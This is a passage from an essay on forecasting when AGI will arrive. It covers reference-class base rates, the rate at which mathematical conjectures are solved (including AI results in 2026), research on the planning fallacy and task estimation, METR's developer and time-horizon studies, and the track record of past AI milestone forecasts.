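Davidson thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. AGI belongs in this group because building it has been a central aim of AI research from the start. He looked at how long about ten successful technologies had taken. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he made a cautious estimate as well as an optimistic one. The cautious estimate gives such a field a 25% chance of success within a hundred years, and the optimistic one gives it 50% within fifty. He also set a floor, because he thought it unreasonable to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century.

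Davidson's second class is a check on overconfidence. In 2020 scientists were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. Giving each of them a high chance of success would imply a transformation every few years, which has not happened. Davidson put the expected number arriving within ten years at less than 0.5, and used this to derive an upper limit on the chance of success for each. He thinks such a check is highly relevant in principle, but he had very little confidence in the precise numbers.

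Another upper limit comes from the history of developments that transformed work and society. People often object that AGI would change the world so much that it isn't a realistic prospect. Davidson quantified this objection by assuming that two such transformations have occurred, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI would be one such transformation, so it can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind. A rate based on two events, neither of them much like AGI, could easily be several times too high or too low.

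The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but haven't proved. It has the best data of the four, but Davidson judged it the least informative because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic), and at least 1/3,000 | 4% or 12%, and at least 0.5% | Most informative |
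| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 9%, or 4% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

Davidson considered all four without a formula for combining them and settled on 1/300, "perhaps higher". The most influential input to his forecast is therefore a judgement about which comparisons deserve attention. He acknowledges this and adds that his reviewers suggested other classes.

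Serious attempts to build something like AGI are the most relevant class, but they have the poorest data. They are rare, so a list of them will be short and its boundaries debatable. Conjectures are the best-measured class because they are plentiful and come with dates, but they are also the least relevant.

### How long conjectures stay open

The figure of 1/170 comes from the research group AI Impacts. According to Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved. It updated the list in 2020.

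Many of the conjectures were still open, so their full lifetimes were unknown. The group handled this censoring with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. For each age at which somebody solved a conjecture, the estimator takes the conjectures known to have been open just before that age and calculates the fraction that stayed open past it. It then multiplies these fractions together.

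Of five hypothetical conjectures, mathematicians solved one after 20 years and another after 60, while three are still open at the ages of 40, 80 and 100. All five reached age 20 unsolved, and four stayed open beyond it, a fraction of 4/5. The conjecture that is now 40 years old then drops out of the count, since nobody knows what will happen to it later. Of the three conjectures observed to age 60, two stayed open beyond it, a fraction of 2/3. The estimated share that stays open for more than 60 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Averaging only the two solved conjectures would suggest that a conjecture stays open for 40 years.

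When the group applied this to its list, an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. On that curve, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, which here is ln 2 ÷ 117, or 0.59% a year. Davidson rounded this from 1/169 to 1/170.

A constant rate is slightly odd. Any such list must mix easy conjectures with hard ones, and the easy ones should be solved first, so the rate at which the rest are solved ought to fall with age, as it does in Davidson's model and under Gott's rule. Perhaps conjectures that become famous are more alike in difficulty than one would expect. There may also be too few old conjectures to detect a decline. The group had to leave the oldest point, at 750 years, out of the fit because the estimated share still open there was zero, which the spreadsheet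 function couldn't handle.

Bergal lists other reasons for caution. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved and remember the solved ones, which would make conjectures look easier than they are. But a problem may also become notable because nobody could solve it, which would make conjectures look harder. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the half-life of conjectures that people still remember may not apply to those posed last year.

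Still, a second dataset suggests that the order of magnitude was right. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved the 300 most-studied problems at a rate of about 1% per problem per year. That is within about a factor of two of the first dataset's rate, even though Binder chose the problems differently and covered a different period.

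### What happened in 2026

In about six months from May 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved 95 of Binder's top 300 problems. At the old rates, mathematicians would have solved about two in that time. The 95 included 32 of the top 100, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. The annual solution rate per problem rose from about 1% to about 60%.

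The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had also expected AI to need decades for a problem of this kind. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found by working with the company's Claude models.

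The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. The project is therefore finished if the goal was a correct proof, but work has barely begun on an explanation that mathematicians can follow.

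Just over three months before the proof appeared, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis, though the attempt improved a long-standing result about how many of the zeros obey it. A forecaster relying on the conjecture data in August would have given the hypothesis about a 0.15% chance of being resolved in the next three months.

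The proof alone was consistent with that forecast. With a half-life of 117 years, 37% of conjectures should last at least 167 years, so the hypothesis had a fairly ordinary lifetime for its class. If it had been the only famous problem solved in 2026, a forecaster could have kept the old rate and attributed the proof to chance, but the other 94 solved that year rule out that explanation.

Many of the solutions came in a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that the results form 372 groups and that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems in all.

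The second number is at least as useful to a forecaster as the first, because most lists of achievements don't mention how many attempts failed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model received. They also note that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which they describe as normal for mathematics at this level.

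Binder's data give little support to the idea that the AI systems had mainly solved a particular kind of easy problem. If they had, the old rate might still hold for the rest. Problems ranked in the top ten were solved at least as fast as those ranked between 101 and 300. Explicit counterexamples, which people had thought AI was especially good at finding, made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of people's results from the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both groups.

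A better explanation is that many more capable attempts are now made each year. Binder estimates that the computation for a successful solution cost $110 on average for the nine problems with usable data. He assumes that a human solution takes at least as much work as an average paper, which is about four and a half months of full-time research. At such prices, a company can try thousands of problems in the time a mathematician needs for one. Some problems cost far more, including the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, for which he estimates $2.7 million of computation.

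The 0.59% figure therefore depended on the conjectures and also on how many mathematicians were working on them, what methods they used, and how much each could do in a year. A rate per calendar year was a reasonable summary as long as the last three changed slowly.

The new rate isn't safe to extrapolate either. Binder ranked problems by how much attention they receive, which is a poor guide to how hard they are. If the problems solved in 2026 were the ones within reach of current methods, the rate will drop for the remaining two thirds, as it should in any mixture of easy and hard problems. Better models could also raise the rate, and six months of data isn't enough to tell which will happen.

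### One problem, three base rates

Consider a famous problem that is still open. P versus NP asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. What is the chance that someone settles it in the next ten years? The problem fits at least three of the classes above, and if each rate stays constant they give these answers:

| Reference class | Rate per year | Chance within ten years |
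|---|---|---|
| Notable conjectures of all periods, from Bergal | 0.59% | 6% |
| The 300 most-studied problems from 1975 to 2025, from Binder | About 1% | 10% |
| The same kind of problem since May 2026, from Binder | About 60% | More than 99% |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, and P versus NP fits all three descriptions. But any single case belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the data can't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

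The logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century with an invented example. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but his doctor couldn't tell from either one whether to send him to Madeira.

The natural remedy is to look at records of Englishmen with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but every narrowing leaves fewer cases as well as making them more similar. Binder's data for 1975 to 2025 include 123 solutions among the problems ranked 101 to 300, but only five in the top ten. If solutions arrive independently, chance alone makes the first rate uncertain by about 9% and the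 second by about 45%. One could narrow the class further, to problems for which mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods can't work. P versus NP has this important property, but so few other problems do that there is hardly any record to consult, and narrowing all the way would leave only P versus NP itself, which is unsolved.

Averaging the classes doesn't avoid the choice either. If a forecaster gives half the weight to the 2026 rate and splits the rest between the two older ones, the chance of a solution within ten years is about 54%, and nearly all of that comes from the 2026 rate. The forecast then depends mostly on the forecaster's opinion about whether that rate will last and whether it applies to P versus NP. Forming that opinion requires knowing how the AI systems work and what solving the problem involves, which is the inside view that the forecaster was supposed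 to leave until the end.

AGI poses the same problem, with less data. One can describe it as an ambitious technology, an unsolved scientific problem, an economic transformation, or the next step in a line of software products that companies improve every few months. People who expect AGI soon tend to favour the last description, while sceptics tend to favour economic transformation. Each side can keep proposing reference classes that suit its conclusion, and there is no agreed rule for when to stop.

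### Is the "outside view" still worth using?

Kokotajlo made a related complaint in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*. The term originally meant something close to reference class forecasting, but he argued that people had come to use it for many other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, drawing a loose analogy, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a prediction sounds too strange to be true. Some of these may be good ways to reason. But the evidence for the outside view comes from studies of the narrower method, so applying the label to a hunch gives it credibility that those studies don't support. He proposed that people drop the term and say what they are doing instead.

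His complaint seems right. For example, someone might call AGI by 2036 absurd on the outside view because people are always predicting that the world is about to change, without listing those predictions or counting how many came true. Davidson develops the same idea more carefully, using a reference class of transformative developments. This gives an upper limit of about 8%, as seen from 2020, which is low but hardly absurd. Readers can also see which assumptions they might dispute, such as the assumption that there have been two transformations.

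Kokotajlo's argument doesn't refute the procedure itself, and the best defence of it begins with Kahneman's textbook. Fox could have compared the team with groups writing curricula, academics writing textbooks, or committees of busy people who meet once a week. It is hard to think of a reasonable class that would have supported an estimate of two years. When the plausible classes agree on a point, it doesn't matter much which of them is right.

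The same holds for part of Davidson's result. His reference classes give probabilities of AGI by 2036 that range from 0.5% to 12%, a factor of more than twenty. But none comes near the 50% chance of success in the first year that Laplace's rule assumes, so they rule out that popular starting point. The spread between classes also shows forecasters how much the answer depends on which class they choose.

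Forecasters who reject reference classes still rely on one. If they trust a detailed plan over the record of similar projects, they assume that such plans are usually reliable, which is a claim about a reference class of plans. That assumption may be true for an engineer who has forecast a hundred similar jobs. For research that nobody has done before, forecasters can check it by looking at how researchers' own estimates have turned out.

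## How well do researchers estimate their own unfinished work?

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who had nearly finished their final-year theses. Each student predicted the day they would hand in their thesis, and also gave a date for if everything went as well as it possibly could and another for if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator later recorded when the theses arrived.

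| Prediction | Average days from the phone call | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

About half of these students took longer than their own worst-case estimate, though hardly anyone should. The table understates the true delay because its 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted when the records stopped two semesters later.

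People believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy, and Kahneman's own team made the same mistake when writing a textbook.

The students' guesses still contained useful information. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did. On average, students took 1.64 times as long as their best guess, and a supervisor who knew that figure from earlier years could have multiplied each guess by it. Asking for worst-case dates worked less well. Those dates were closer to the truth on average, but the typical miss was still 23 days, the same as for the best guesses, because some students now guessed far too late.

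In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They predicted that the academic tasks would take 5.8 days on average, but the tasks took 10.7. The students were on average 74% sure of meeting their dates for these tasks, and 37% of them did. Buehler and his co-authors had told some students that their predictions would be checked. Those students were equally optimistic, so the optimism wasn't just an attempt to look good.

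### Ignored or misremembered?

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people take the inside view and ignore their past experience. To test this, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their recorded thoughts were plans for doing the work. Only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about how earlier work had gone.

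When the students did recall a late project, they tended to blame outside causes that were unlikely to recur. A student who thinks an essay was late because the printer broke has no reason to allow extra time for the next one. In another experiment, the researchers told students to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the optimism disappeared. People who predicted when someone else would finish guessed too late.

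Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed a rival explanation in 2005, that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Someone who remembers a ten-hour job as a seven-hour job will allow seven hours for the next one, however carefully they think about it.

Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found similar errors in people's estimates of past and future durations. Experience with the task and a delay before estimating affected both in the same way. In Roy and Christenfeld (2008), *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, people overestimated how long tasks took if they lasted less than two minutes and underestimated longer ones, whether they were remembering or predicting. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students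 how long they had taken to count paper or write an essay before asking them to predict how long a similar task would take, and the predictions improved.

Reminding people of the past should be enough if they ignore it, but they need written records if they misremember it. Experiments support both remedies, I suspect partly because the two groups measured different things. Buehler's students predicted when they would finish, while Roy's participants predicted how long they would spend on a task. A student may know exactly how long an essay takes to write and still be wrong about when they will find the time. Research plans can contain both errors, since the finishing date depends on how much work remains and how much of each year people spend on it.

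### Estimates made at work

Professionals estimate better than students, at least on small jobs, so students might simply be bad at planning. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) draw on their earlier review of studies from software development and many other fields, which found that estimates were typically off by 20% to 30% and were too high about as often as too low.

Large projects, however, usually take longer than estimated. Most of the software estimates in the review were for small tasks, where people were accurate or even too cautious. Among projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20%. More can go seriously wrong in a longer project, and planners are more likely to forget something.

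Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports the reverse pattern in companies' records of short software tasks, with the shorter ones underestimated and the longer ones overestimated. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because ordinary random error can produce either pattern, depending on whether the tasks are sorted by estimated or actual time. Suppose a developer estimates 8 hours for one task and 12 for another, and both take 10. The task with the shorter estimate was underestimated and the one with the longer estimate was overestimated. If the developer instead estimates 10 hours for both and they take 8 and 12, the task that took less time was overestimated and the one that took more was underestimated.

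Projects can also overrun when estimates are right on average. Suppose four teams want to do a project that would take any of them three years, and they guess two, three, three and four years. If the funder picks the team that guessed two years, the project will overrun by 50%. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people select among their own projects in a similar way. They start the ones they expect to be quick and drop the ones they expect to be slow, so their pessimistic mistakes never show up in the records.

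People also mean different things by an estimate. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers to explain estimates they had just given, 37% said they had assumed no unexpected problems. Another 27% had given the most likely time, 5% the median, and 9% a time that would very probably be enough. The remaining 22% didn't know what they had meant. If a manager treats all of these as medians, the overruns will be partly due to misunderstanding what the developers meant.

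Asking for a range doesn't solve this, because people make the range too narrow. In one study, students gave minimum and maximum times for programming tasks. These ranges should have contained the actual time in 98% of cases, but did so in 57%. People may also have a reason to avoid wide ranges. When software professionals compared four imaginary developers, 55% rated the one who answered "between 500 and 1500 work hours" as the least competent, though that answer was the most likely to be right.

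### Why adding up the steps gives too low a total

People are often advised to split a large task into parts and estimate each one. This usually raises the total, because people remember work they would otherwise have forgotten, but it doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. In an experiment with an office task, the estimates of two groups who estimated the whole task were 13% and 26% too low on average, while those of groups who estimated the parts were 0% and 8% too low. In a study of software development, splitting also raised the estimates but made them less accurate.

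Even when a researcher correctly lists every step of a project, adding up the time estimates can give a misleading total. Suppose a project has five steps that must happen in order, and the researcher's median estimate for each is one month, meaning the step is equally likely to take more or less time than that. These medians add up to five months.

A common way to represent the long right tail of such durations is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Its width is set by a number called sigma. With a median of one month and a sigma of 1, a step takes between about 11 days and 2.7 months in two thirds of cases. Its mean is then

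median × e^(sigma² ÷ 2) = 1 × e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 months

The mean total for five steps is about 8.2 months. If the steps are independent, the median total is about seven months, and the chance of finishing within five months is about one in four. The researcher's estimate for each step was unbiased in the sense that half of such steps finish early. The mistake was to add the medians as if they were means, which doesn't work when the distributions are lopsided.

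The calculation so far assumes that every step works the first time. If each attempt instead has a 70% chance of working, and the researcher has to repeat a failed attempt from the beginning, each step takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, attempts. This raises the mean total to 11.8 months.

The plan may also be missing steps. Each unforeseen step of the same kind adds another 2.4 months on average, so two of them bring the total to about 16.5 months:

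| What the estimate includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Five medians added together | 5 months |
| The long tail of each step (mean) | 8.2 months |
| A 30% chance that each attempt fails (mean) | 11.8 months |
| Two steps that nobody foresaw (mean) | 16.5 months |

The researcher could estimate the first two corrections from records of similar work, but they are much less informative about steps that nobody has thought of. Surprises can also shorten a project. If a new method makes two of the original five steps unnecessary, the mean falls from 11.8 months to 7.1.

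These figures hold whether or not the steps are independent, but the spread around them depends on independence. If a single cause stretches or shrinks all five steps by the same factor, the mean for steps that always work is still 8.2 months, but the chance of needing more than twenty months rises from roughly 3% to 8%. Real projects usually have some shared causes of delay, such as an unreliable instrument or a weak team.

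Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give a real example of the adding problem. An IT project recorded estimates for 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than expected and 196 took more. The project still overran by 15%, because a few tasks took four or five times as long as planned and the time saved on others wasn't enough to offset them. In a separate set of 4,000 software projects, the median overrun was about zero, but the mean was 107%. So someone can be well calibrated on the typical task and still be badly wrong about the total.

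### Did the developers know whether AI was helping?

Estimating is harder when the way of working changes, as it has for programmers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether experienced programmers could tell how much AI tools were speeding them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task.

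For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average answers and results come out like this:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the result was far from the speed-up the developers expected. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction in completion time and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%, although the researchers paid them more for accurate answers.

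As with the student theses, the developers were much better at judging which tasks would take longer than at judging how long the tasks would take overall. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, both with and without AI, but the developers were wrong about whether AI shortened the tasks.

The developers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up, even though they had recorded their own times. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. They would have had to average many tasks of varying difficulty to notice the slowdown. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

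The tools in this trial are long out of date, so it provides little evidence of how useful AI is now. METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

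METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

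The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The measured slowdown is therefore a weaker estimate for all of a developer's work. This bias doesn't explain why developers misjudged the tasks they submitted, because they made their predictions before the tasks were randomly assigned.

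People who know about the first trial may now be more careful in their estimates. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them about three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had raised the value of their work, and METR suspects that they were thinking of the gap between perceived and measured gains.

### Human times for tasks that nobody was timed on

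Estimates of human working time also affect forecasts of AI itself. METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so METR has to assign every test task a human completion time before it can rate any system.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR estimates the time a task takes people. METR hires skilled contractors, gives most of them the same instructions as the AI systems, and records how long they take. It then uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average does. If two contractors finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is √(4 × 9), or 6 hours.

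Failed attempts don't count toward the rating. If a third contractor worked on the task for 16 hours and gave up, counting that person as having finished at 16 hours would raise the rating from 6 hours to 8.3, and the true figure could be higher. Kwa and colleagues left failures out because some contractors lacked the right expertise and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early on difficult tasks. But they acknowledge that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the attempts on such tasks succeed.

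When a task has no successful timed attempt, METR's researchers estimate its time using runs from less strictly controlled quality tests and the times for similar tasks. They did this for 21 of the 169 tasks in the original set. Such estimates became much more common as METR added longer tasks to keep up with better AI systems. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the updated set.

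The ratings of the strongest systems therefore rest largely on people's guesses about how long other people would take. It isn't clear whether these guesses are too long or too short. People tend to underestimate their own long tasks, but Buehler's observers overestimated how long others would take. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

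The choice of whom to time can matter even more than errors in timing. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take someone who knows the software roughly half an hour to an hour and a half. METR says its ratings are closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time an experienced one would.

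If every human time were too high by the same factor, the AI systems' time horizons would be too high by that factor, but their measured growth rate would be right. Errors that vary with task length harm a forecast more because they change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example in a different set of software problems, whose human times were guesses. The guesses seemed especially low for the easiest problems, which made older and weaker AI systems look worse than they were. Time horizons on those problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

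### When the task is new

The thesis students needed 1.64 times as long as they predicted, and large software projects overran by a median of 20%, but it isn't clear that either figure can be used to adjust researchers' estimates for AGI. Other people had already written theses and built software, so the students and developers knew that their tasks were possible and, for the most part, what they would have to do.

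The limited evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. Roy and Christenfeld found that people didn't underestimate how long a task would take when it was new to them. This fits their explanation, since someone who has never done a task has no memory of it to distort. But the thesis students were much too optimistic even though they had never written a thesis. They may have been scaling up from memories of shorter essays. In any case, a task that is new to one person is very different from one that nobody has ever done, and a laboratory task of a few minutes can't show how people estimate work that may take decades.

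Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen observe that errors are largest where people have little earlier experience. That is a reason to expect AI researchers' estimates of when AGI will arrive to be far off, but we can't infer from it whether they are too early or too late. For unfamiliar work too, adding up the median estimates for each step will usually give a total that is too low. But this assumes that the list of steps is roughly right, and a discovery could make the list much longer or much shorter.

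AI researchers have predicted when machines would reach goals smaller than AGI, such as winning at Go or writing a working program. Many of those dates have now passed, so these predictions can be checked against what happened. There are no earlier cases of AGI to compare with researchers' estimates of how long it will take.

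## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

AI researchers have made dated forecasts since the field began, so the oldest have had about seventy years to come true. In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues requested funding for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer, studying how machines could use language, form concepts and solve problems that only people could solve. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer. This was a more modest forecast than building a thinking machine in two months, which is how people sometimes retell it. Nobody can grade the forecast, because McCarthy and his colleagues didn't specify what would count as a significant advance.

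Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who both attended, made forecasts that are easier to check. In 1957 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess took four times as long as they expected. How late the theorem was depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, which would make the forecast 29 years late. If that result is too minor, the forecast was 59 years late, since AI solved famous problems in 2026.

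In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They couldn't in 1985, and plenty of manual work is still beyond them.

Governments have also set dates. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. It cost more than 50 billion yen. The engineers built fast parallel machines for logical inference, but by 1992 none of the machines could hold a conversation.

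### How typical were the famous failures?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in forecasts of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They found 95 forecasts that gave a date in a collection of public statements about AI made since 1950. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and compared it with the year the forecast was made.

More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common range. Experts disagreed widely. As a group, their forecasts were much like those of non-experts and like older forecasts that had already failed.

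People often take the clustering as proof that the forecasters were guessing. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a similar observation called Platt's law, that people always predict that transformative AI is about thirty years away. He suggests thirty years is a comfortable answer because it is soon enough to interest the audience but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

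Predicting every year that AI is the same number of years away isn't necessarily irrational, because the median wait stays the same if the hazard rate is constant and known. A median of twenty years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, there was about a one in seven chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without success, which should have made people doubt the rate but didn't rule it out. The experts' disagreement is a better reason to distrust their forecasts, because they can't all have had good evidence for such different dates.

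A collection of public statements also has a selection problem, since someone who expects AGI in twenty years is more likely to write an article about it than someone who has no idea. *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), by Luke Muehlhauser for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concludes that there was a period of great optimism from about 1956 to 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it by quoting the boldest people. After about 1973, few experts publicly discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the next few decades. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied rules to a narrow commercial task.

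Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the dated forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. So the 95 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 95 independent opinions would be. They show that some prominent people were badly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how wrong the typical AI researcher was in 1965.

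### Research programmes that named a date

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI far more capable than people to act as its developers intend. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power.

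The forecast will almost certainly fail, although the four years run until July 2027 and other people at OpenAI still work on alignment. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it didn't yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely, and that it couldn't assume alignment would keep pace with the abilities of its systems. Much of the trouble was organisational, as it was for the curriculum teams that never finished their textbooks, and an estimate of how hard a problem is doesn't include the chance that the people working on it will leave.

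OpenAI's next dated goals have gone better. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Altman repeated the announcement at a developer conference three weeks later (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

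OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on human direction, and both make a large difference to whether a system qualifies. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

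OpenAI published more measurements in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. If the goal had been a system that finishes most day-long tasks alone, OpenAI would probably have missed it.

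This was still a good forecast by the standards of the field. Altman named a month, hedged his claim, and was right under a reasonable reading of it. He also had advantages that Simon lacked, since he was looking only eleven months ahead, had seen unreleased systems, and could direct a large company's staff and computers towards the goal. The same company then decided whether it had succeeded. The March 2028 result would be more informative if an outside judge assessed it with a test fixed in advance.

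That date also depends on how fast people choose to go. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that as OpenAI announced the intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer, after a security incident. A few longer pauses could make the forecast wrong even if it was right about the difficulty of the research.

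### What the same researchers got right and wrong

Surveys give a fairer picture than famous quotations because researchers answer the same questions whether or not they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a series of surveys from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers asked about AI that could do everything and about smaller milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay.

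In 2023 Alexander graded the median forecasts that 352 researchers made in 2016 for 32 AI milestones. By then, six of the forecasts had turned out too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the range that the researchers were 90% sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, but it hadn't.

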